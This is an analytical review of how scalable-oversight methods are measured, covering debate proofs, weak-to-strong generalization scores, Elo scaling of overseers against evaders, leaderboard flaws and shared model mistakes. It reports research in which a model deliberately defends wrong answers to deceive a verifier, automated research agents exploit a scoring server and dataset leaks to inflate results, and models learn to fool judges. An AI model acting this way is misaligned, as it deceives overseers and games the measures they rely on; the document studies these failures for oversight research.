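*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) later connected the judge's workload to the guarantee by counting how many bits of a debate the judge must read for the guarantee to hold. One debater writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other points to a faulty step. The judge reads the pointer and three one-bit values. For a computation with a million steps, the pointer takes about 20 bits, so the judge reads about 23. The proof assumes debaters of unlimited ability,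 and nobody has yet shown that debates between real language models work this way.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives a guarantee for one model and a person who makes mistakes. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser has a list of 100 requirements to check against the records. In each round, the organiser picks one at random. If the schedule has a conflict, a correctly performed check finds it with a probability of at least 1%, whatever the model says. If the organiser performs 90% of checks correctly, a bad schedule passes a round with a probability of at most:

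1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991

To keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, the organiser needs 332 checks in a row to pass. Going through the list once would take only 100 checks but could miss a lone conflict 10% of the time.

The same researchers also ran simulations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended a deliberately wrong answer to each of 198 difficult science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the verifier, accepted 6% of these answers. It accepted 9% when Sonnet had instructions to keep up a convincing defence and knew that the verifier was a smaller model. The researchers explain that these results are not evidence for a bound, because a bound has to cover every way of deceiving a verifier and the simulations covered two.

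Average rates may not hold for another set of questions. When Sonnet was not told to deceive, Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers to the science questions and 67% of its right ones. On a harder exam, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones.

Even guarantees for the same task can't always be ranked. In another of the researchers' examples, a person checks a model's multiplication of two large tables of numbers. With the reliability they assume, redoing the whole calculation accepts a wrong result at most 6.2% of the time and a right one at least 93.8% of the time. Running five small random tests instead lowers the first limit to 3.3%, but also lowers the second to 91.1%. The choice therefore depends on whether the user needs a guarantee of fewer than 5% false acceptances or one of at least 93% true acceptances.

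Protocols also differ in the conditions their guarantees require. Debate needs two models of similar ability, one of them honest. The method in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) needs only one model, but in the paper's main setting the final result must stay the same when a small share of the human judgements are wrong. This excludes a contract that fails because of one bad clause. A developer choosing between the two guarantees has to decide which condition is more likely to hold, and can't tell this from either error rate.

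### Tasks without clear answers

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that affects guarantees as well as scores. It examines a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on making the next AI safe. At the end, researchers or agents must combine the findings into a probability that the next model is scheming. Much of this work consists of what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

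Oversight protocols often split a hard question into smaller ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the smaller questions still require judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned test model reveals about the next real model. Splitting helps only if people judge the parts better than the whole, and it is unclear how far this is true of alignment research.

The parts are also correlated, and the paper argues that existing protocols have no good way to combine them. Debate breaks a claim into a series of deductions, so the claim is true if every deduction is sound. But a safety assessment combines probabilities that may all be wrong for the same reason. The paper gives the example of ten studies that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming.

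As an invented example, suppose researchers start with a 50% probability that a model is scheming, and each of ten studies halves the odds. If the studies are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the studies show nothing, the probability is about 5%, roughly fifty times higher. Each study may still be correct on its own terms, so a protocol could achieve perfect judge accuracy on all ten without anyone noticing that the combined estimate is wrong.

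Bowkis and colleagues also warn about agents that optimise a metric. Agents already optimise PGR, and may later design their own metrics. A flaw in such a metric would affect all the research that relied on it. A single flaw could do more damage if the whole field used one scale.

The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment. Its central objection applies to several measures as much as to one, because adding measures doesn't supply the missing answers. The researchers suggest testing on sandwiching tasks, finished research whose results a model hasn't seen, and predictions of correlated events. Researchers could score these tests because the answers are known. Supporters of a common scale could accept much of the objection and score whole assessments instead of separate questions.

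### The reply from supporters of one scale

Supporters can also answer the argument about cost. Once researchers fix the task and the budget, a frontier gives one number for each method. In the code-review example, PGR ranks method A first with a budget of one minute and method B first with a budget of one hour, and both rankings are correct. Researchers can instead fix the quality and compare costs, as Chatrath and colleagues did with their 76% target.

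Researchers can similarly summarise a guarantee by reporting how many checks a person must perform for a given task and given limits on both kinds of error. The result still doesn't belong on the same scale as an average. A proven limit of 5% and an observed error rate of 6% look almost equal, but only the proven limit would still hold against a new kind of deception.

The strongest argument for a shared score is that researchers need a way to recognise progress. Suppose a new version of method A gains two points at one minute and loses three at one hour. With only a collection of measures, its developers and their rivals could each report the result that suited them, and nobody could say whether the method had improved.

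Fixing a budget shifts part of the dispute to which budget to use, because choosing one minute also means choosing method A. Researchers could limit this problem by agreeing on a few standard tasks and budgets before testing begins. Chatrath and colleagues take a similar precaution in their study. They select an oversight policy on one set of cases, freeze it, and check on fresh cases whether it meets the target.

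## Whether the floor and the ceiling can be trusted

Agreeing on tasks and budgets in advance would not resolve a more basic doubt about performance gap recovered (PGR). Only one of the three scores in its formula, the student's, comes from the method under test. The other two are the floor and the ceiling. If either is wrong, or if they are close together, a method's PGR can rise or fall a lot even though the method hasn't changed.

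### Small gaps and large errors

Suppose a weak teacher solves 11.4% of the problems on a mathematics test and the ceiling model solves 19.6%. The gap is 8.2 points, so an error of one point in the student's score moves PGR by about 0.12. With 500 questions, a score near 20% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, or 0.22 on the PGR scale. Reducing that to 0.05 would take about 9,500 questions. The floor and the ceiling have sampling errors too.

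This floor and ceiling come from *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* by Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), who trained a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on answers from a 7-billion-parameter one. To remove unreliable answers, they had the weak model answer each question ten times and kept only the questions where its most common answer made up at least a chosen share of the ten. In a second stage, they had the newly trained strong model answer the discarded questions and added its consistent answers to the training data.

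Shi and colleagues worried that 500 questions might be too few, so they repeated the tests on a set about ten times as large. The floor fell to 9.3% and the ceiling rose to 20.1%. They compared 13 settings of the filter, including these five:

| Share of answers that had to agree | Accuracy, 500 questions | PGR | Accuracy, larger test | PGR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30%, then 40% in the second stage | 21.8% | 1.27 | 20.9% | 1.07 |
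| 30%, then 30% | 21.4% | 1.22 | 21.3% | 1.11 |
| 30%, one stage only | 21.2% | 1.20 | 20.0% | 0.99 |
| 40%, one stage only | 19.6% | 1.00 | 17.6% | 0.76 |
| 30%, then 50% | 19.4% | 0.98 | 19.5% | 0.94 |

PGR fell in 12 of the 13 settings. Seven settings beat the ceiling on the small test, but only three did on the larger one. The best setting changed, and the 40% filter went from slightly ahead of the last setting in the table to far behind it.

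Shi and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the small test was a reliable substitute, and attributed the lower PGRs to the weak model's lower score. That explanation doesn't fit most of the results, because a lower floor raises PGR for students that score below the ceiling and reduces it only for those above. With the 40% filter, PGR fell because the student's accuracy dropped by two points while the ceiling rose by half a point. Choosing the best of many settings on a small test also favours settings that scored well by luck, and their scores tend to fall on a retest. The small test was good enough to show that filtering helps, but not to rank filters that differ by a point or two.

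A much smaller gap makes PGR almost meaningless. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to predict which of two replies people would consider safer. On one dataset, the weak teacher scored 87.97% and the ceiling model 88.05%. The test had 1,222 pairs of replies, so this gap of 0.08 points equals about one pair. Plain weak-to-strong training had a PGR of about 10, and another method had a PGR of 42 after beating its teacher by only 3.4 points. On a second safety dataset, that method scored 8.5 points below its teacher.

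Le and colleagues kept PGR so that readers could compare their results with earlier work, but warned that it can take extreme values when the gap between floor and ceiling is small. They also reported the simple difference in accuracy between student and teacher, on the training dataset and on others. A small gap doesn't inflate this difference, but the difference doesn't show how much room for improvement remains.

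Sometimes the weak teacher beats the ceiling model. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) calls PGR invalid in this case and leaves those cells of its results table blank. On a test of common sense, the teacher scored 89.4%, the ceiling model 89.1%, and the best student 90.0%. The formula would give that student a PGR of −2, even though it beat both of the other models. A student that scored only 86.6% would get about +9, because the student and the ceiling model would both be below the teacher, making the formula's numerator and denominator both negative.

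The same pair of models had a valid gap of one point on grade-school mathematics, but plain training left the student 2.4 points below its teacher, for a PGR of −2.4. If researchers averaged that figure with results from other tasks, it could outweigh several successes.

### Students that beat the ceiling

A PGR can exceed 1 for reasons other than noise. The ceiling is one model's score after one kind of training, and another kind may produce a higher score. A weak teacher may also provide information that the strong model lacks.

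*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tests this possibility with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. On test questions that the teacher got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the students were right 42.2% of the time. The students had therefore learned some things from their teachers that the ceiling models had not learned from correct labels.

On average, the teachers scored 4.1 points above the untrained strong models, the students 7.4 and the ceiling models 11.2, which gives an average PGR of 0.46. The researchers proposed a higher ceiling that also counts what the teacher knows. It is 14.1 points above the untrained models and lowers the students' PGR to 0.33. Students may be unable to reach this higher ceiling, because they would have to know which model to believe whenever the teacher and the ceiling model disagreed, but the usual ceiling is clearly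 not an upper limit.

The same experiment also bears on what PGR measures. The researchers used one training method throughout, and the students gained more on tasks where they and their teachers made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between teacher and student. A team could therefore improve its results by choosing a less similar pair of models, without improving its method.

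### Comparing the student with a strong model trained on few labels

Researchers could do without the weak teacher and give its few correct labels directly to the strong model. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, turn this choice into a second measure, the outperforming ratio (OPR):

OPR = error of the strong model trained on the few correct labels / error of the student

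Error here is the average squared distance between a model's prediction and the true value. OPR can be calculated without a ceiling. A value above 1 means the weak teacher was worth using, while a value below 1 means that training the strong model on the few correct labels would have given a better result with less computation.

Dong and colleagues worked out both ratios for a simple kind of regression, in which each model relies on a limited number of features of the data. The weak model uses d_w features, the strong model uses d_s, and k is the amount of overlap between them. The data include N labels from the teacher and n correct labels, which contain random noise of size σ². The table below gives the expected errors if this noise is the only source of error. Its last two columns use d_w = 200 and d_s = 100, as in the researchers' simulations. The sample sizes, n = 401 and N = 10,000,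 are invented, and σ² is set to 1.

| Model | Expected error | k = 90 | k = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak teacher | σ² × d_w / (n − d_w − 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Student | σ² × (k + (d_s / N)(d_w − k)) / (n − d_w − 1) | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Strong model, few correct labels | σ² × d_s / (n − d_s − 1) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Ceiling model | σ² × d_s / (n + N) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When the overlap is large, OPR is 0.73, so the developers would have done better without the weak teacher, even though the PGR of 0.55 looks like a success. When the overlap is small, PGR rises to 0.95 and OPR to 5.6. The student copies the teacher's mistakes on features they share, but treats its mistakes on other features as random noise and averages them out.

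In the researchers' simulations, a student with a large overlap also beat its teacher but not the strong model trained on few labels. Adding correct labels could lower both ratios even though every model in the comparison improved. PGR therefore depends on how much data the teacher had, and two teams using the same method can report different values because one trained its teacher for longer.

Researchers can use OPR to answer a practical question that PGR does not address, one similar to the choice that Mallen and Belrose studied with their labelling budgets. But OPR becomes very large when the student's error is near zero, and researchers still need correct answers to measure either error.

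### Anthropic's automated researchers

The largest PGR experiment so far tested how far AI agents could raise the score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. They chose this problem because a program can score the results, which isn't true of most AI safety work.

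The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The gap between them was substantial, and each training run took less than two hours. The researchers built three datasets of two-answer questions:

- Chat preference, where the model predicts which of two replies people preferred.
- Mathematics, where it judges whether a solution is correct.
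- Code, where it judges whether a program is correct.

Each dataset had one test similar to the training data and one that differed from it. For the second test, for example, the mathematics dataset used competition problems from a different source, and the code dataset used harder problems. PGR covered both tests.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work on the chat data, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents then worked for five more days, or 800 hours across the nine copies, and reached 0.97. Computing and model use cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague research direction. The agents shared findings and code, and sent predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Agents without assigned directions soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three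 times the human score.

One of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.68, trained the strong model first on the labels its teacher was most confident about and then on all of them. Another, which had a PGR of 0.78, used the strong model's predictions from before training to estimate how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong, and corrected the labels accordingly.

The comparison with people was uneven. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones, build on the researchers' implementations, and submit results without limit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the unlimited submissions meant the test set was no longer fresh. The chat dataset also has no correct answers in the usual sense. A PGR of 0.97 means the student predicted people's preferences almost as well as a model trained on those preferences, which is different from being right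 about which reply was better.

To test whether the methods worked elsewhere, the researchers applied two of them to the mathematics and code datasets. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary published in April, reports that the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the strong model's abilities before training, and that the model was much weaker at judging code.

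They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The 0.5-point improvement was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method with a PGR of 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 therefore remains untested in production.

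Wen and colleagues think the trial failed because the untrained model's preferences between replies were not clear enough for the method to correct the labels. They had asked the model only to pick one of two replies in a single step, and suspect that letting it reason first might have worked better. They also give a more general explanation, that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them. One failed trial isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. But it does show that a method can reach a PGR of 0.78 with two small models and still produce no measurable gain in a production model.

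Some of the agents' high scores came from patterns in the datasets that revealed answers and from exploits of the scoring server, rather than from supervision. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. Nobody on the team had predicted the exploits, and when the researchers closed some of them, the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was so strict that it would have interfered with the research.

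The agents developed their methods on the chat dataset because it was the most resistant to such exploits. On the mathematics and code datasets, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the tests designed to differ from the training data, because those tests contained the same patterns. A method can therefore pass an ordinary test of generalisation without learning anything from its teacher.

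Wen and colleagues advise researchers to let agents work with several domains and datasets, then test the resulting methods on entirely new ones. They see evaluation design as the next bottleneck in such research, because agents can now produce ideas faster than people can establish which ones work. Anthropic adds that people should inspect the methods as well as the scores.

### When nobody can supply correct labels

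All these problems arise on tasks where researchers know the answers. On the tasks that oversight methods are meant for, researchers can't train a ceiling model without known answers to train on. They can't measure the floor or the student's score either, because accuracy can only be measured against known answers. PGR is therefore undefined on those tasks.

Even when human labels are available, they may make a poor ceiling. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a way to train models without outside labels, which it presents as a special case of weak-to-strong training. The method matches or exceeds human supervision on a range of tasks, including training a general assistant. If a model can do better without human labels than with them, a ceiling based on those labels is too low, and a method that recovers the whole gap only matches the performance that human labels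 allow.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual test sets make unsupervised elicitation methods look too good. In most of these tests, truth is the most noticeable difference between the answers, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without these properties and tested methods that use either no labels or only labels from easier tasks.

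When a prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. The researchers asked for political statements to be labelled for factual correctness, but nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. In another test, the methods had to detect malicious computer commands after seeing almost only safe ones. Only one method did well, and it had learned from a separate, easier task. On a mixture of mathematics and political opinions, the methods were roughly as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics.

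In each case the researchers discovered the failure because they had an answer key. Canavan and colleagues warn that without one, a method's failures could go unnoticed until one was catastrophic, for instance when developers relied on the method to catch an AI breaking the law in ways people would miss. They did not test weak-to-strong training, though they note that some of its training objectives resemble those they tested. Their experiments show that related methods can fail this way, but not how often the methods scored with PGR would.

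### What would justify extending the results

Supporters of PGR can reply that researchers don't need a ceiling for every task. They can measure a method where people can check the answers, then argue that it will work where people can't. Radhakrishnan's proposal to test oversight in fields such as cryptography relies on this argument. Wen and colleagues also rely on it when they hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong training would help agents work on problems that nobody can score. The argument is reasonable, but it needs evidence that success on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't.

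Developers could extend a result to a new task by applying the same method with new labels from a weak teacher, or by training a model on a checkable task and using that model on the new one. The agents' methods provide evidence about the first approach, with encouraging results for mathematics and mixed results for code. A stronger test would apply a method, without changing it or its settings, to many new domains that other people had chosen. If PGR stayed high in nearly all of them, and researchers could predict the exceptions, they would have some reason to expect the method to succeed in a domain without an answer key.

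Le and colleagues provide evidence about moving the trained model. They used six datasets of human or model preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, trained students on one and tested them on others of the same kind. On a new dataset, an ordinary student fell 6.4 points short, on average, of a strong model trained on that dataset's own correct labels. The researchers split this shortfall into two parts:

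- 5.2 points remained even when the strong model had learned from correct labels on the original dataset.
- 1.2 points came from using a weak teacher's labels in place of correct ones.

Weak supervision thus caused less than a fifth of the loss. This is encouraging for weak-to-strong training, but a ceiling measured on one dataset is a poor guide to what a model can do on another. Researchers who want to use a trained model in a domain where its answers can't be checked need to report both parts of the loss, since even a PGR of 1 would remove only the part caused by weak supervision.

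The test domains should also contain the difficulties developers expect in real use. Canavan and colleagues recommend including misleading features that are more noticeable than the truth, very unequal numbers of good and bad examples, and questions the model can't answer. They add that success on their own datasets would not be enough, because real tasks may present difficulties nobody has anticipated.

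Tests can also cover differences in model size. Chen and colleagues scored methods by "safety headroom closed" and found that the best ones still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. That is more encouraging than the production trial with Sonnet 4, but evidence for oversight would need to show that PGR holds steady as the strong model grows and the teacher stays the same.

An explanation of why a method works would also help if it identified conditions that developers could check without an answer key. For example, the label-correcting method needs a strong model with clear preferences before training, and developers can measure how clear those preferences are without knowing which ones are right. In the production trial, they could have used that check to see that the method was likely to fail. A favourable result would be weaker evidence that the method will work, since a model can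 clearly prefer the wrong answers.

Some tasks can be checked only at great expense, perhaps by a team of experts working for weeks on each answer. A hundred checked answers, chosen at random, would be too few to train a ceiling model but enough for a rough test. If a student were right on 80 of them, its true accuracy would probably be within about eight points of 80%. Developers could then detect a serious failure on the real task, though they couldn't distinguish two good methods. If experts can't check even a few answers, developers have only indirect evidence from other domains.

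## Whether one capability rating predicts oversight success

Fitting Elo scaling curves requires wins and losses and a measure of each model's capability, but no ceiling. To predict how a new overseer would do against a new system, Engels and colleagues take both models' general ratings from a leaderboard and convert them to game ratings using the fitted curves. This works if models with the same general rating are about as good as each other at overseeing, and likewise at evading oversight.

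### Five pairs of debaters and judges

Some of the best evidence on this assumption comes from Elasky and colleagues, who were studying when debate helps, not testing scaling curves. In their protocol, one copy of a strong model writes a solution and argues for it. Another copy, the critic, agrees or disagrees with the solution. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. Elasky and colleagues compared this protocol with consultancy, which has no critic.

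The tasks were 976 competition programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of solutions the judge rightly puts in a class, FP the number it wrongly puts there, and FN the number it wrongly leaves out. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 for correct solutions and zero for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

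The table shows the gain from debate alongside the capability gap, measured as the difference between the share of problems the debater solves alone and the share the judge solves alone.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves | Judge solves | Gap | Gain over consultancy (macro-F1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.737 | 0.652 | 0.085 | +0.140 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.677 | 0.590 | 0.087 | +0.014 |
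| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.652 | 0.520 | 0.132 | −0.002 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.605 | 0.288 | 0.317 | +0.157 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.500 | +0.140 |

Debate gave a clear gain in three of the five pairings. In the other two, the data rule out a gain of more than about three to five points, but not a smaller one.

The larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair worked on the same programming problems and had almost the same capability gap between debater and judge, yet debate helped only the Qwen judge. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% intervals for the two gains (0.105 to 0.178 for Qwen and −0.009 to 0.037 for gpt-oss) do not overlap. The gaps are also similar when measured in odds, as in an Elo-type rating. The debater's odds of solving a problem were 1.50 times the judge's in the Qwen pair and 1.46 times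 in the gpt-oss pair.

Where debate helped, it lowered the share of wrong solutions that judges approved by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed the share of correct solutions they rejected. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's opening verdict rather than the later speeches.

### What predicted the gains

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. They compared the critic's macro-F1 with that of a judge given only the problem and the solution. The critic scored slightly below the judge in the gpt-oss pair and only 0.7 points above it in the smaller Qwen pair. Solving problems and checking solutions are different skills, so a debater can be much better than a judge at one and about equal at the other.

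A more obvious predictor, whether a debater is better at checking solutions than at producing them, failed to predict whether debate would help the judge. All the debaters were better at checking, including the two whose judges gained nothing from debate. A debater's skill at checking is of little use to a judge who checks just as well.

The successful judges also treated the critic's objections as claims to check, for instance by working through an input on which the critic said the program would fail. The researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had done its own checking. In the three successful pairings, judges checked for themselves in 91% to 100% of cases when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases after consultancy but only 31% after a debate, when it tended to summarise the critic's statement instead. The smaller Qwen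 judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%.

In each of these five pairings, the critic's advantage and the judge's habit of checking were either both present or both absent, so the pairings can't show whether one matters more.

To see how much the judge mattered, the researchers gave the transcripts from the larger Qwen pair to a stronger judge, the 122-billion-parameter model that had acted as debater and critic. Separately, they tried a simpler prompt with the original judge. In the original prompt, they had instructed the judge to work through an example, treat the debater's defence as biased and name a failing input before rejecting a solution.

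| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35B, original prompt | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.140 |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.073 |
| 122B, original prompt | 0.805 | 0.837 | 0.033 |

The simpler prompt almost halved the gain without any change of model, so no rating of the models could have predicted that difference. The stronger judge reduced the gain to less than a quarter of its original size because it did better after consultancy, while its score after debate barely changed. Supporters of a single rating could still cite the smaller gain as evidence, since upgrading the judge had also closed the capability gap, but the nearly unchanged debate score weakens that case.

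A much stronger judge was hardly any more successful after a debate, probably because the original judge already scored within three points of the critic whose verdict it was using. In that pairing, the critic's ability seems to have limited how often oversight succeeded, and a rating for the judge would not show this. The result counts against the scaling curves despite two fair points in their defence. The curves predict how often oversight succeeds, whereas the study's main measure is the gain over another protocol. They also use both models' ratings and not just the gap between them, and both models in the larger Qwen pair scored about six points higher on the problems than their gpt-oss counterparts.

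Because they tested only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis that their data support. Both puzzle pairings succeeded and the puzzles were much harder than the programming problems, so they can't fully separate the critic's advantage from broader differences in capability. They add that checking claims and classifying answers are also capabilities, but more specific ones than a solve rate measures. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found that how thoroughly models learned to fool a judge was more closely related to the judge's own skill than to the capability gap, but had too few pairings to separate the two explanations.

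### Problems with the leaderboard

Elasky and colleagues measured capability on the task itself. Scaling curves use a broader measure, the Chatbot Arena rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million Chatbot Arena comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Every score contains some luck, so the highest of 27 will on average be too high, even if all the versions are equally good.

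To test this on the real leaderboard, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so a difference of that size was ordinary noise. It estimated that private testing gave an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected this advantage to disappear as new votes came in. It also promised to label scores provisional after heavy private testing, until users had cast 2,000 new votes. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere,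 which enters models on the leaderboard.

LMArena's reply is fairly convincing for the scaling curves. The ratings of the 14 models that Engels and colleagues tested spanned 274 points, so random errors of 10 or 20 points would flatten the fitted lines slightly but wouldn't create a trend or hide a strong one.

The concern about training for the leaderboard is harder to dismiss. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data and tested them on 500 difficult prompts from leaderboard users. According to a model judge, the copy trained without leaderboard data beat a rival model 23.5% of the time, and the copy with 70% leaderboard data beat it 49.9% of the time, a gain of about 205 points on the chess scale. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objects that this test, with its fixed prompts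 and model judge, doesn't represent the live leaderboard. The experiment still shows that a model can get much better at winning this kind of comparison without scoring higher on general knowledge.

Ratings of older models are also difficult to compare, because a model keeps its rating after the leaderboard retires it and stops showing it to users, even if the mixture of prompts later changes. By the researchers' count, the leaderboard had retired 205 of the 243 models, often without announcing it. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% of the total in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through such a change altered the final ranking. Anyone who fits a line from older, weaker models to newer, stronger ones may therefore be comparing scores from what are in effect different tests.

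### Why distances matter as well as order

A leaderboard can put models in the right order and still get the distances between them wrong. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) compared Elo ratings of 55 models based on people's votes with ratings based on the judgments of eight model judges. The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.98. But their ratings differed from those based on people's votes by an average of 27.5 to 63.4 points, depending on the judge.

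Model judges tended to rate weak models too low and strong ones too high, which made the predicted win probabilities too extreme. Kargi and Salinas attribute this to the usual practice of recording each comparison as a win, a loss or a tie. Their judges scored replies out of ten on six criteria, so a reply could win by a wide margin or by a fraction of a point. Recording both as a win discards that difference. When Kargi and Salinas converted the margin into a probability of winning and fitted the ratings to that, they reduced the average error to 17.9 points.

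People cast the votes behind the oversight study's general ratings, so this is not a direct criticism of its curves. But it matters to anyone who wants to extend those curves cheaply by having models vote instead.

A stretched scale can make researchers overestimate a weaker Guard's chance of winning. In a hypothetical game where each side's game rating rises by one point for every point of general rating, and a Guard and a Houdini with equal general ratings are evenly matched, a Houdini 400 general points ahead would leave the Guard a 9% chance of winning. If researchers fitted the lines using model-judged ratings that exaggerated every distance by 40%, they would find slopes of 0.71 instead of 1. Applying these slopes to a 400-point gap on the human leaderboard, they would expect the Houdini to lead by only 286 points in the game and would put the Guard's chance at 16%.

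If researchers used the same stretched ratings throughout, the errors would cancel. A uniform stretch also reduces the Guards' and Houdinis' slopes by the same factor, so it can't change which is steeper. An uneven stretch is a bigger problem. If only the strongest models' ratings are too high, their game ratings will seem to level off, and researchers may mistake this leaderboard error for the curve's upper plateau.

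### What debaters believe

Even a perfect measure of general capability would leave out some things that affect oversight, including whether a debater believes what it is arguing. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave each model one Elo rating for defending its own position and another for defending the opposite one. Every model rated higher when defending its own position, and the gap was large enough that a single debating rating for each model would hide much of the variation.

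The debaters' general capability ratings don't show whether their beliefs will help or harm oversight. If a capable model usually believes the true answer, the debater assigned to that answer has an advantage, which helps the judge. If the debaters share a false belief, the debater defending it has the advantage.

The format and the question also affected the verdicts. When debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every matchup. On a given question, the judge chose the same position in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were debating, which suggests that its own opinion had a large influence. A single model judged all the debates. Because the questions were subjective, Carro and colleagues could measure persuasion but not how often the judge was right.

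### Shared mistakes

Two overseers with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how many of a system's mistakes they catch. For example, a system might answer 100 yes/no questions and get 20 wrong. Its overseer gets 30 of the same questions wrong and checks each of the system's answers against its own. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the overseer will give the same wrong answer on about six of the system's 20 mistakes and miss them. If the overseer's 30 mistakes include all 20 of the system's, it will miss all 20. In both cases, the overseer's accuracy is 70%, 10 points below the system's.

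*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* describes a way to measure this overlap:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The correction is necessary because accurate models often agree even when their mistakes are unrelated. On yes/no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of the questions by chance. If they instead agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for how confident the models are and, on questions with more than two options, whether they chose the same wrong answer.

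The same study had nine model judges mark 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being marked. One large Qwen judge estimated that a small Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

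Among 130 models, the researchers also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. If this trend continues, a curve fit to today's models could overestimate how well oversight will work on future ones, because future overseers would share more blind spots with the systems they check. But the evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions. Nobody has shown that making an overseer less similar to the system it checks, without changing its capability, improves oversight by a predictable amount.

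The debater and judge came from the same family of models in all five pairings in the debate study. Elasky and colleagues did not measure how much the two models' mistakes overlapped, so shared mistakes may account for some of the variation in the results.

### The case for keeping a general rating

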